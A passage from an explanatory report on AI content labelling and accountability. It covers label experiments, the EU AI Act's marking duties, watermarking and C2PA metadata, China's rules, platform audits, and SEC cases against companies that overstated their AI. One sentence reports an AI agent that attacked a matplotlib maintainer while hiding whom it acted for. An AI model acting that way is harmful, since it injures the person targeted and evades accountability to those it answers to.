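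Labels made fakes less believable by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The two wordings worked equally well. Pawelczyk and colleagues think this is because people treat any label as a general signal to be careful. However, in an earlier American experiment that they cite, by Wittenberg and colleagues, "Manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as "AI-generated". Vermont's blunter notice may therefore work better than California's, but the evidence is divided.

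The German study also found that labelling some pictures made people slightly more trusting of the rest. Unlabelled pictures gained 0.019 on the same scale, about a fifth of what the labelled fakes lost. This could matter in American elections. Most of the AI ads in the midterm campaign carried no disclosure, and labels on the others might make the unlabelled fakes slightly more credible.

The detailed figures are less worrying. Real photographs gained 0.024, which was statistically significant, while unlabelled fakes gained 0.011, which was not. If that pattern is right, labels mainly helped people believe true pictures, which would be a benefit, but the sample was too small to tell whether it is. Participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and only 3 percent placed themselves on the political right.

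Labels affect belief in written news too. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC web page. Half saw a version that ended with a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT, and they rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale. The drop is small, but the sample is the best of any of these experiments because the survey company chose people at random from British addresses rather than recruiting volunteers from an online marketplace.

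The penalty shrank when readers saw a short explanation of generative AI beforehand, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to grow. Together with the AAPC finding about technically knowledgeable viewers, this result suggests that part of the reaction comes from unfamiliarity and may fade as people get used to AI.

Not every experiment finds that labels make people more doubtful. In a Chinese study, they made misinformation more credible.

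### Persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, began with the possibility that an AI label could work in either direction, since some readers distrust machines and others take them for experts. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write arguments for four little-discussed policies:

- research into engineering the climate
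- importing medicines
- paying college athletes
- making social media companies liable for what users post

In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each rated their support for one of these policies from 0 to 100, read the argument, and rated their support again. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the argument, some were told that a human policy expert had, and others were not told who wrote it.

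Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. In the AI group, 94.6 percent of people believed that an AI wrote the message, and 89.3 percent of the human-expert group believed their label. But the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the message was. Compared with no label, its estimated effect was a gain of 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). A loss of even a fifth of the message's effect would fall outside that range. The label also did not significantly change readers' ratings of accuracy or their willingness to share the text.

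Some of this may be due to the label's wording, because "expert AI model" is more flattering than any description a state requires. The messages were also calm, factual and free of known errors, and Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that an AI label might do more damage to messages in a more personal or emotional style. Even with these messages, older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

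The kind of content each label was attached to can explain why these results differ from the German ones. A photograph persuades people because they take it as a record of something that happened, which an AI-generated image is not. An argument for paying college athletes doesn't depend on its author in the same way, since readers can weigh the reasons themselves. A label on the shredder film would therefore probably have a larger effect than the same label on a leaflet about the senator's voting record, even if AI had made both.

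Wang and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation because it measured several reactions in the same people. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy and readers' interest in learning more about basic income, but it had no significant effect on their support for the policy. Readers can rate a report as slightly less accurate and still keep the opinion they had, or even the one the report gave them. A study showing that labels reduce trust is therefore poor evidence that they protect voters from persuasion.

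People's behavior may also differ from their survey answers. For *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues had 2,870 British adults read a real article about protests in California, then offered them the publisher's weekly newsletter. The article carried either a news agency's photograph, with or without a credit, or a nearly identical AI image, with or without a label. In all four groups, between 36.5 and 39.3 percent signed up.

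Many readers were confused about whether AI had made the image they saw. When asked afterwards, 47.2 percent of those shown the real photograph without a credit thought AI had made it, compared with 45.8 percent of those shown the unlabelled AI image. Crediting the real photograph reduced the figure only to 42.9 percent, but labelling the AI image helped people recognise it as AI-made.

People who thought the picture was synthetic were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues' conclusion that beliefs drive behaviour is plausible, but they randomly assigned pictures, not beliefs, and asked about the picture only after people had decided on the newsletter. Readers who already distrusted the publisher may instead have been more likely to call its photograph a fake.

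### The right to know

A defender of labels can argue that they should be judged by whether they inform readers, not by whether they change how persuasive a message is. Readers may want to know that a machine wrote something, even if they then decide that it makes a good case. On this view, the important result in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is that almost everyone who saw the AI label thought an AI had written the message, compared with only 31 percent of those who saw no label.

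Gallegos and colleagues similarly conclude that reducing persuasion should not be the main reason for a labelling policy. They still expect labels to make the origin of messages more transparent, and they mention other possible benefits that they did not test, such as helping people choose what to read.

The right to know is a good argument for accurate labels, but many state disclaimers are too general to satisfy that right. The AAPC's sentence, "manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", is modelled on the least specific wording that states require, and viewers can't tell from it whether AI retouched a background or invented a speech. Readers may assume the worst. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi that found people considered headlines labelled "AI-generated" less credible even when they were true, partly because they assumed that a machine had done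 all the work. A notice explaining what the AI changed would inform people better, but it would be longer and might need small print, which the AAPC's viewers failed to notice.

### Labels and sponsors together

None of these experiments varied both the sponsor's name and an AI label on the same advertisement. Adena and colleagues came closest. They credited the agency and the photographer on their real photograph and identified OpenAI's image generator in the label on the AI image, but no picture appeared with both the credit and the label, and the publisher was always the same.

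Losing trust can discipline a sponsor only if people trusted it to begin with. The New York University and AAPC experiments used advertisements from candidates. If unknown groups escape punishment for their attack ads, as Ridout and colleagues' work suggests, an AI label on an ad from USA Forward might make people doubt the scene it shows without harming USA Forward.

In a better test, three groups would see the same AI-made attack ad, one with no sponsor notice, one with the standard "paid for by" notice and one with a list of top donors. Half of each group would also see an AI label. Researchers would then ask participants separately whether the scene happened, what they think of the sponsor and how they would vote.

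## The European Union's duty to mark AI-generated content

Most American states with labelling laws put the duty on the people who publish an AI-made advertisement. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, also puts a duty on the company whose tool made the content. This could help accountability, because a mark the tool adds automatically might lead back to that company even when the person who posted the file wants to stay hidden. Whether the mark can be traced to the company depends on what it has to contain.

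### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to advertising, news, entertainment and customer service as well as politics. It distinguishes providers, which put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, which use one professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four duties. All four have an exception for criminal investigations, and the table gives the other main exceptions.

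| What people encounter | Who has the duty | What the duty is | Other main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot or AI agent | Provider | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Audio, images, video or text that AI made or altered | Provider | Add a machine-readable mark and supply a way to detect it | Standard editing and minor changes |
| A system that reads emotions or sorts people by their biometric data | Deployer | Tell people that it is operating | None |
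| A deepfake, or AI-written text that informs the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Disclose the use of AI openly | Text that has had human review and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

The exception for editing is narrow. Spell-checking and red-eye removal need no mark, but AI-written summaries and photographs in which AI has replaced someone's face must be marked.

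The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the one in most American election laws. It covers objects, places and events as well as people, so an AI image that makes a product look better than it is can count. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, because nobody would think it was real. Satirists must also disclose their deepfakes, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This might address the American judge's objection that California's compulsory disclaimer would ruin a joke.

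People acting in a purely personal capacity can post a deepfake on social media without a label. The provider's hidden mark is then the only disclosure Article 50 requires. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duty under the article, but the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

If the committee in the invented case showed its film of the senator in Europe, it would be the deployer and would have to label the shredder scene. If it had hired an advertising agency and let the agency decide whether and how to use AI, the agency would be the deployer instead. Neither would have to put its name in the label. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires the sponsor's name. A European viewer should therefore learn both that AI was used and who sponsored the film, but under two different laws.

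National market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce Article 50. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). This enforcement comes much closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than a label alone, since an official can demand documents and impose a penalty. However, the provider is accountable only for marking the file, not for the film's effect on the senator.

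The authorities have had little time to use these powers. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply on 10 June 2026, and the official findings that the Code is adequate came on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Article 50 took effect on 2 August. Under an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Images, audio and video from before 2 August need no mark or label.

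### How the marks work, and how they disappear

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single marking technique is yet good enough for most content. Companies that sign the Code must therefore mark images, audio, video and formatted documents with both signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark inside the content itself. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and plain text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs neither.

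The Code does not specify a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), which sets such standards for the news industry, thinks that only C2PA fits the description. The name comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group behind the standard. It works roughly like this:

1. The AI tool writes a short record, the manifest, stating that AI made the content.
2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the content, and adds this to the manifest.
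3. It signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate identifying the key's holder.
4. Anyone with checking software can recalculate the hash and test the signature. If both match, the record really came from the key's holder and nobody has altered the content since.

This metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't include the original's manifest. Many websites and apps drop the metadata when they re-encode uploads to save space. Cropping changes the picture, so the old hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports C2PA can add a new signed record, but many programs don't support it.

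A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In text, it is a statistical bias in the choice of words. Researchers at the University of Maryland published a design in 2023 in which the software uses each word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" part and a "red" part, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick a green word next. Readers don't notice the bias, but a detector that has the rule can repeat the division for every word and count the green ones.

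Suppose the two parts are equal. Unmarked writing would then be about half green, so 200 words would contain around 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If the detector finds 140, the text's score is

z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

Unmarked writing would score this high about once in 100 million times. A 50-word text with the same bias would score only 2.8, which helps explain why the Code exempts short texts.

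Paraphrasing replaces some words and breaks up the sequence of others. If it destroys the pattern in 120 of the 200 words, the expected number of green words falls to 116 and the score to 2.3. More than one in a hundred unmarked texts would score at least that high by chance, so anyone who treated this score as proof would wrongly accuse many human writers.

Image watermarks usually use two neural networks. One makes tiny changes to pixels across the whole picture, and the other is trained to detect those changes even after cropping or compression. The mark can survive a screenshot because the screenshot copies the pixels. It weakens with tighter cropping or heavier compression, and redrawing the picture with another AI model may remove it altogether.

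Providers must also supply a detector, in most cases free and open to the public. It looks for the provider's own metadata and watermark, so a negative result could mean that the file is genuine, came from another company's system, or lost its marks. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI without needing a mark, mature enough to meet the legal standard. They also let companies restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can be misleading.

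The Code lists alterations that marks should withstand as far as technically feasible, including cropping, recompression, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. No recognised benchmark exists yet, so companies test their marks against internal ones. Outsiders can try out a detector but have no agreed standard to judge it by.

### Does a mark have to name the company?

Under the Code, the signed metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the content, but need not record whose AI it was. In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues only "encourage" providers to include the names of the system and the company, and say they "may" add the model's identifier and version number. The Code defines both words as indicating voluntary measures. Slaughter and May, another law firm, describes an earlier version of the Code in which the metadata would have included information about the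 content's provenance and a signature of the AI system.

DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) compares the marks to the hallmarks on silver, which can show the metal, the place and year of testing, and the maker's initials. The EU requires a mark showing that content is AI-generated, which corresponds to the stamp for the metal, but leaves it optional to name the model's maker, which corresponds to the initials.

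The European Commission also writes that marking focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". "Who" here means the person using the tool. To protect that person's privacy, providers should not process information about them to mark or detect content. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, had complained that a draft of the Code neglected privacy in its section on signed metadata. The final text encourages richer metadata only if it leaves out privacy-sensitive information.

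A mark can still identify a company indirectly. A C2PA certificate shows who signed the record, which will often be the provider. A positive result from a provider's own detector shows that its system made or altered the file. Users can download that result as a signed record with a timestamp and a hash of the file, and the senator could attach this record to a complaint.

Fact-checkers don't know which company's detector to try, so they currently have to upload a picture to each one in turn, according to IPTC. The Code requires signatories to fix this by 2 February 2027. One option is a public "signpost" in the file that shows which detector to use. Another is a shared detector run by a group of companies, which would be more convenient but might report only that one of the group's systems made the file. According to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin,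 2026), Google is already working on its SynthID watermark with other AI companies, including Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and OpenAI.

Marks and detectors may also point to the wrong company. In the invented case, the company that adapted the video model for advertising would be the provider, because it put the modified system into service under its own name. But the Code lets a provider rely on marks and detectors from the developer of the underlying model. If the adapting company did this, a positive result might point to the developer instead. The optional model identifier would not solve this problem, because it identifies the model rather than the company that adapted it.

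The mark does not have to identify the committee or its donor. A provider's records might help find the committee, but the Code makes logging outputs optional and creates no general duty to keep users' prompts.

The Commission treats AI agents differently. Under its guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, partly for accountability. When an agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer, he did not know whom it was acting for. However, the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, so a company could reasonably argue in court that it does not have to name its users.

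### China's labelling rules

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI-generated files to carry a hidden metadata label with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Content that could confuse or mislead the public must also carry a visible label. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata and tell viewers when content is, or may be, AI-generated, whereas Article 50 gives them no such duty. Users can ask a provider for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then keep records of the request for at least six months.

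An official investigating a fake video in China therefore has a better chance of finding the company behind the tool, and perhaps the user. But a screenshot removes metadata in China as easily as in Europe. The authorities could also use the records to find a government critic. The EU reduces that danger by keeping users' identities out of its marks.

### Who signed the Code

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, so 56 organisations signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. Meta signed even though it had refused to join a separate EU code on general-purpose AI models in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of that earlier code, Euronews (2025) reported in its coverage of both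 companies' decisions. Meta (2026) still warns that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people.

The Commission's list of signatories does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, Adobe or TikTok. This does not mean that they refused, since the Code remains open for signature and companies can comply in other ways. Article 50 still binds them for any product it covers. Companies that do not sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. The Commission expects them to explain how those measures compare with the Code's, and it expects that they will face more requests for information.

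### How much AI content carries a label

Audits are most reliable when reporters post AI-made material themselves, because they know what should carry a label. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted several hundred AI-made images and videos on large platforms and found that only about 30 percent received the correct label. The same year, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of where it came from. Both tests predate the application of Article 50, so they show how platforms handled labels voluntarily.

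*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a much larger count, released in October 2026 by Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software. Resemble searched Meta's public advertising archive for the names of 509 companies and collected 37,768 images and videos. Its own detector flagged 3,379 of them, or 8.9 percent. Only two of the flagged files came from ads whose text mentioned AI. Resemble also checked 971 files for provenance metadata and found none.

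Resemble has an interest in these results because its detection models look more useful when more AI content is unlabelled, and the report's last page advertises them. The company also chose the test, ran it with its own software and decided what counted as a disclosure.

Detector errors would affect the 8.9 percent figure most. If the detector wrongly flagged 2 percent of genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 flagged files would be false alarms. At 5 percent, more than half would be. Resemble calls every rate "a floor", partly because it did not check the sound in most of the ads. But a rate is a floor only if the fakes Resemble missed outnumber the genuine files it flagged.

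The low rate of disclosure is harder to explain by detector error. Even if nine in ten flags were wrong, two disclosures among the remaining 338 files would be a rate of only 0.6 percent. The larger problem is that Resemble's search of the advertisement's text would miss a label inside the picture or one that Meta displayed separately. The missing metadata is also ambiguous, since the AI tools may have added metadata that Meta's systems removed when advertisers uploaded their files.

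The count is good evidence that advertisers rarely mention AI in their text, but it doesn't reliably show how many broke Article 50. Resemble could not determine where most of the ads appeared, so many may never have reached anyone in the EU. Some may date from before August, and 30 percent of the fakes that Resemble classified were not photorealistic, which makes them less likely to count as deepfakes.

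Platforms can also penalise users who don't label AI-generated content. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending posts by users who fail to label realistic AI-made images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). For creators who depend on recommendations to find an audience, this may matter more than action by a regulator. Instagram admits that its systems will sometimes make mistakes, and creators can ask for a review.

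## Securities law: named parties, audited facts and false claims about AI

American securities law has required both kinds of disclosure since the 1930s. A company that sells shares to the public must name the people who run it and its large shareholders. It must also describe its business and publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. If it misstates an important fact, both the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors can bring a case against it. Economists have argued for sixty years about whether these duties do any good, so there is much more evidence on them than on AI labels. Since 2024 the SEC has also used the law against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do.

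### Who has to answer

The law calls a company that sells shares or other securities an issuer. Two acts of Congress, in 1933 and 1934, created four disclosure duties, which Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) summarise in *The Value of Knowing*. A company listed on a stock exchange had to:

1. Register with the SEC, giving three years of accounts, a description of the business, and the names and pay of directors, officers and anyone who owned more than 10 percent.
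2. File regular financial reports, and report important events as they happened.
3. Tell shareholders before they voted about the directors' qualifications, the executives' pay and any dealings between the company and its leaders.
4. Report how many shares its officers, directors and large shareholders held, and any changes.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the registration statement contains a false statement of a material fact or leaves out one that it should have included. They can sue the issuer, its directors, everyone who signed the statement, the banks that underwrote the sale and the accountants who certified the accounts. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The issuer is liable even for an honest mistake, while the others can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care.

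Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the 1934 Act, covers false or misleading statements connected with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in private companies. Investors find it harder to use because they must show that the speaker lied or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the rule's ban on misleading statements. A company can therefore stay silent about where its AI comes from without breaking that ban, but if it raises the subject, it can't mislead investors by telling them only part of the truth.

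Both provisions cover only material facts. In *What SEC AI Disclosure Rules Have to Do with Union Bargaining*, Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, quotes the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. Velazquez adds that many investors use a rule of thumb of 0.5 percent of gross profit. By that measure, a possible loss of $2 million would be material for a company with a gross profit of $400 million.

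This test ties the law to investors' interests. Suppose the company that adapted the video model in the invented senator case were publicly listed. It might have to tell investors whose base model it relied on, if losing access to that model would hurt its business. But the senator could not sue over the shredder film under section 11 or Rule 10b-5, because those provisions protect people who bought or sold securities.

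### What investors gained from the accounts

The economist George Stigler thought most of this regulation was unnecessary, because companies would provide any information that investors valued enough to cover its cost, and the courts could deal with companies that lied. In 1964 he compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955, and found that buyers had done little better, relative to the market, after the law than before it. George Benston reached a similar conclusion in 1973. Many companies on the New York Stock Exchange already published their sales figures before the 1934 Act, and he found no measurable benefit from making the others do so.

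The law professor Edmund Kitch notes, in a comment published with Greenstone and colleagues' article, that the original laws were hard to study because nearly all securities were unregulated before them and regulated afterwards. A better opportunity came in 1964, when Congress extended the four duties to larger companies traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange. Greenstone and colleagues studied 240 companies that had not been filing regular reports and now faced all four duties, and another 738 that were already registered and filing reports, so only the third and fourth duties were new to them. They compared these companies with similar ones on the exchanges, whose duties had not changed.

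Between January 1963 and November 1965, shares in the first group outperformed the comparison group by about 0.08 to 0.15 percent a week, depending on the statistical model. Over 149 weeks this adds up to between 11.5 and 22.1 percent. In the next 58 weeks, when there was almost no news about the law, the advantage disappeared. Two of the five estimates were not statistically significant by the usual standard. But in a separate test, shares in both groups gained about 3.5 percent in the ten weeks around the SEC's announcement that a company had complied. Companies complied on different dates, so a general rise in the market is unlikely to explain this gain.

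Greenstone and colleagues think disclosure made managers work harder for shareholders, for example by making it riskier to overpay themselves or buy companies unwisely. That would be a form of accountability. Kitch suggests a simpler explanation, that investors paid more for the shares because researching them had become cheaper. As evidence, Kitch points to the 738 companies that added only the third and fourth duties, which deal with conflicts of interest and insider trading. These duties should have helped most if misbehaving managers were the problem, but those companies gained only 1.9 to 8.4 percent over the full period, which was not statistically significant.

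The companies' profits offer some support for the first explanation. Relative to the companies' initial market value, profits in the newly regulated group grew 35 to 44 percent more than those of exchange-listed companies between 1962 and 1966. Lower research costs for investors would not obviously raise profits. Some of the shareholders' gain may still have come at the managers' expense, but the study could not measure how much.

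Kitch's comparison is a poor test of disclosing facts against disclosing names, even though the third and fourth duties are largely about people. The 738 companies had named their directors, officers and largest shareholders when they registered, so the 1964 law added detail about people investors could already identify.

### Safety records that were already public

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law mainly about banks, also made SEC-registered mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements regarding coal or other mine safety* covers citations, proposed fines, deaths and "imminent danger" orders, among other things. Mine operators already reported this information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, a federal agency, which published it on its website.

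Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the disclosure rule reduced safety citations by about 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent. The drop in productivity suggests that the mines made real changes and did not just improve their paperwork.

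Investors seem to have noticed records in the financial reports that they had overlooked on the agency's website. A company's share price typically fell 1.4 percentage points more when a safety citation appeared in both places. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent danger order if the company had reported it to the SEC. However, *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* (Awuah-Offei, 2020) compared mining companies with their peers and found no significant effect on share prices, though its results were preliminary and it called for a larger sample. If investors did not react, the fall in injuries would need another explanation, such as executives paying more attention to records that now appeared in reports they had to sign.

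In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, securities law scholar Karen Woody objects that the rule stretches the idea of materiality too far by using financial reports to bring about social change. She also objects that it misses every mine whose owner isn't registered with the SEC, however dangerous the mine. This second objection would apply equally to a rule that made listed companies report AI incidents, since many AI developers are private.

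The study is still the best evidence in this field that the location of a disclosure can matter as much as its content. The financial reports put each mine's record under the name of the company that owned it, in documents investors already read. An AI developer's test results might also get more attention in an annual report than on a web page, at least from investors.

### Does it help to name the auditor?

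The partner who led a British audit used to sign in the audit firm's name, but Britain then required partners to sign in their own names. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) examined the first year. Companies made fewer of the unexplained accounting adjustments that can indicate manipulated profits, and were less likely to meet an earnings target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which warn that the auditor found something wrong in the accounts or could not check part of them. Audit fees also rose. British audits generally improved compared with those of similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

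In 2009 the American regulator of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), raised the idea of a similar signature. Audit firms warned that naming partners in the audit report could expose them to lawsuits under section 11 (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019, *What's in a Name?*). Under the board's eventual compromise, which took effect on 31 January 2017, the partner still signs in the firm's name, and the partner's own name goes on a separate form on the board's website up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing.

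Cunningham and colleagues found little immediate change in audit quality. They compared companies whose auditors had to name the partner for the first time with companies that had already identified the partner at shareholder meetings, and with companies whose audit reports came just before the rule took effect. Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect, but companies did become quicker to recognise bad news in their profits. Fees rose by about 4 percent relative to the first comparison group, but not significantly relative to the second.

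Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported that American audit quality rose significantly in the rule's first year. However, they compared audits before and after the rule without a control group. Cunningham and colleagues also saw several measures rise in that simple comparison, but the apparent benefit mostly disappeared once they added control groups. Those controls make Cunningham and colleagues' result more convincing for the first year.

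The British rule seems to have worked better, perhaps because signing a report in person makes a partner more careful than appearing on a form. That explanation looks weaker in light of the Netherlands, where partners had to start signing their own names and researchers detected no substantial improvement in audits compared with Britain. Another possible reason is that the British rule put the name in the audit report, while the American compromise was partly intended to limit partners' exposure to lawsuits. American partners also faced more lawsuits and closer inspection to begin with, so there may have been less to improve.

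A name can also become more useful as a record builds up behind it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) presents a later American study by Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson. They found that when one of a partner's clients had to correct its published accounts, shares in the partner's other clients did worse than those of other companies affected by the correction, by an average of 0.86 percentage points. Investors could make this connection only if they knew that the companies shared a partner. The study shows that investors used the name, but not that the partner's later audits improved.

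### The machine at the drive-thru

Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant technology company, sold a voice system that took drive-through orders at fast-food restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settlement order issued on 14 January, found that the company had misled investors about both who made the system and what it could do. Lawyers call such exaggeration "AI washing", and StoneTurn's *Next Generation Compliance* describes the case as the first of its kind against a public company.

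| What Presto told investors | When | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The voice system used "our technology" | November 2021 to September 2022 | A supplier's technology ran every unit in commercial use |
| The system eliminated human order taking | October 2022 to May 2023 | Workers abroad entered every order on the units that used Presto's own technology |
| The system completed at least 95 percent of orders without intervention | January 2022 to January 2023 | The figure counted interventions by restaurant staff, but not by workers elsewhere |

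Presto began developing its own technology in early 2022 and put it into restaurants that September. Software turned a driver's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who typed in the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the driver. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, could complete some orders by itself, but people still entered about 70 percent of all orders.

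Presto's executives knew the claims were a problem. One complained in January 2023 that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto raised about $9.5 million from investors that May, after receiving almost $50 million from a sale of shares in September 2022.

Outsiders would have had trouble discovering this by testing the product. The false claim was about how the system got its results, and a driver who ordered a burger would have got the right one whether software or a person entered the order. The SEC could investigate how orders were entered because it had the power to demand internal records.

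Presto had mentioned its supplier, Hi Auto, in a January 2022 press release that described developing the product in partnership with that company. The SEC considered this inadequate because investors could not tell from it that Presto depended entirely on Hi Auto's technology for its units in commercial use. A rule that only required AI companies to list their partners would also leave out how much each company depends on them.

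The supplier's role mattered to investors. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank asked Presto whether the supplier was providing the underlying AI, and whether Presto could keep serving its largest customer if the supplier left. They needed to know who had built Presto's product to work out what the company was worth.

Presto corrected its statements only after learning that it was under investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed Hi Auto's role and its use of human workers. In November it said that people intervened in more than 70 percent of orders, and in December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version. At most other restaurants using Presto's technology, people intervened in every order.

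The SEC charged Presto under section 17(a)(2) of the 1933 Act, which covers misleading statements made in selling securities and requires only negligence. It also found that Presto had no established process for checking its filings. Presto agreed to an order to stop breaking the law, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine and said it had considered the company's financial condition. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares. The order included no action against any individual executive.

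The SEC's investigation fits Bovens's definition of accountability. But the consequence was mild and came more than a year after the last share sale, so it did little for anyone who had bought shares because of the false claims.

### Delphia, Global Predictions and Nate

In March 2024, the SEC brought its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI that would help it choose investments, but it could not do this. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts, claims that the SEC said were false or misleading. Both firms settled, Delphia for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000.

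These cases were only about capability claims, and everyone already knew which firms had made them. Knowing the firms' names wasn't enough to protect clients, who could not see how the advisers chose investments. The SEC could hold the firms to account because the law gave it a named party and a specific claim to compare with the facts.

Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, could face much more serious consequences. He had told investors that AI completed purchases for users. Prosecutors say that human contractors did the work and the true automation rate was effectively zero. StoneTurn reports that the SEC and the Department of Justice filed parallel charges in April 2025, accusing Saniger of fraudulently raising more than $42 million. The criminal charges carry possible prison sentences.

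Nate was a private company, so it did not have to publish the kind of reports that Presto filed, but the ban on fraud still applied when it sold shares to investors. An AI developer that has not sold shares to the public, such as Anthropic before its 2026 prospectus, is usually in the same position. It must not lie to its investors, but much of what it tells them can stay private.

### A proposal for AI disclosures

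On 4 December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend that companies disclose more about AI (SEC, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 2025). The committee can only advise, but Velazquez, who presented the recommendation, notes that the SEC must respond in writing.

Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee wanted each company to define what it means by "artificial intelligence" and describe how its board oversees the technology, if it does. Each company would also report any material effects of AI on its internal operations and on its products for consumers. Internal effects could include job losses, and an airline might explain how it uses AI to set fares. The committee proposed fitting these disclosures into existing reporting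 rules and giving companies up to a year to prepare.

The committee argued that current disclosures are too inconsistent for investors to compare. It cited figures showing that 60 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, treat AI as a material risk, but only 40 percent make AI-related disclosures. If both figures are right, at least a fifth of the companies in the index saw a material risk and did not report it. But the figures may use different definitions, so the gap needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence that companies are breaking the law.

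At the same meeting, SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea of new rules. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) argued that existing rules already require companies to report material effects, risks and uses of AI, and that the SEC should not write special requirements for "every 'new thing'" that affects a business. He repeated the point in March in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (Atkins, 2026) and warned that too much information could obscure what matters. Ben-Shahar and Schneider have a similar worry about consumer forms.

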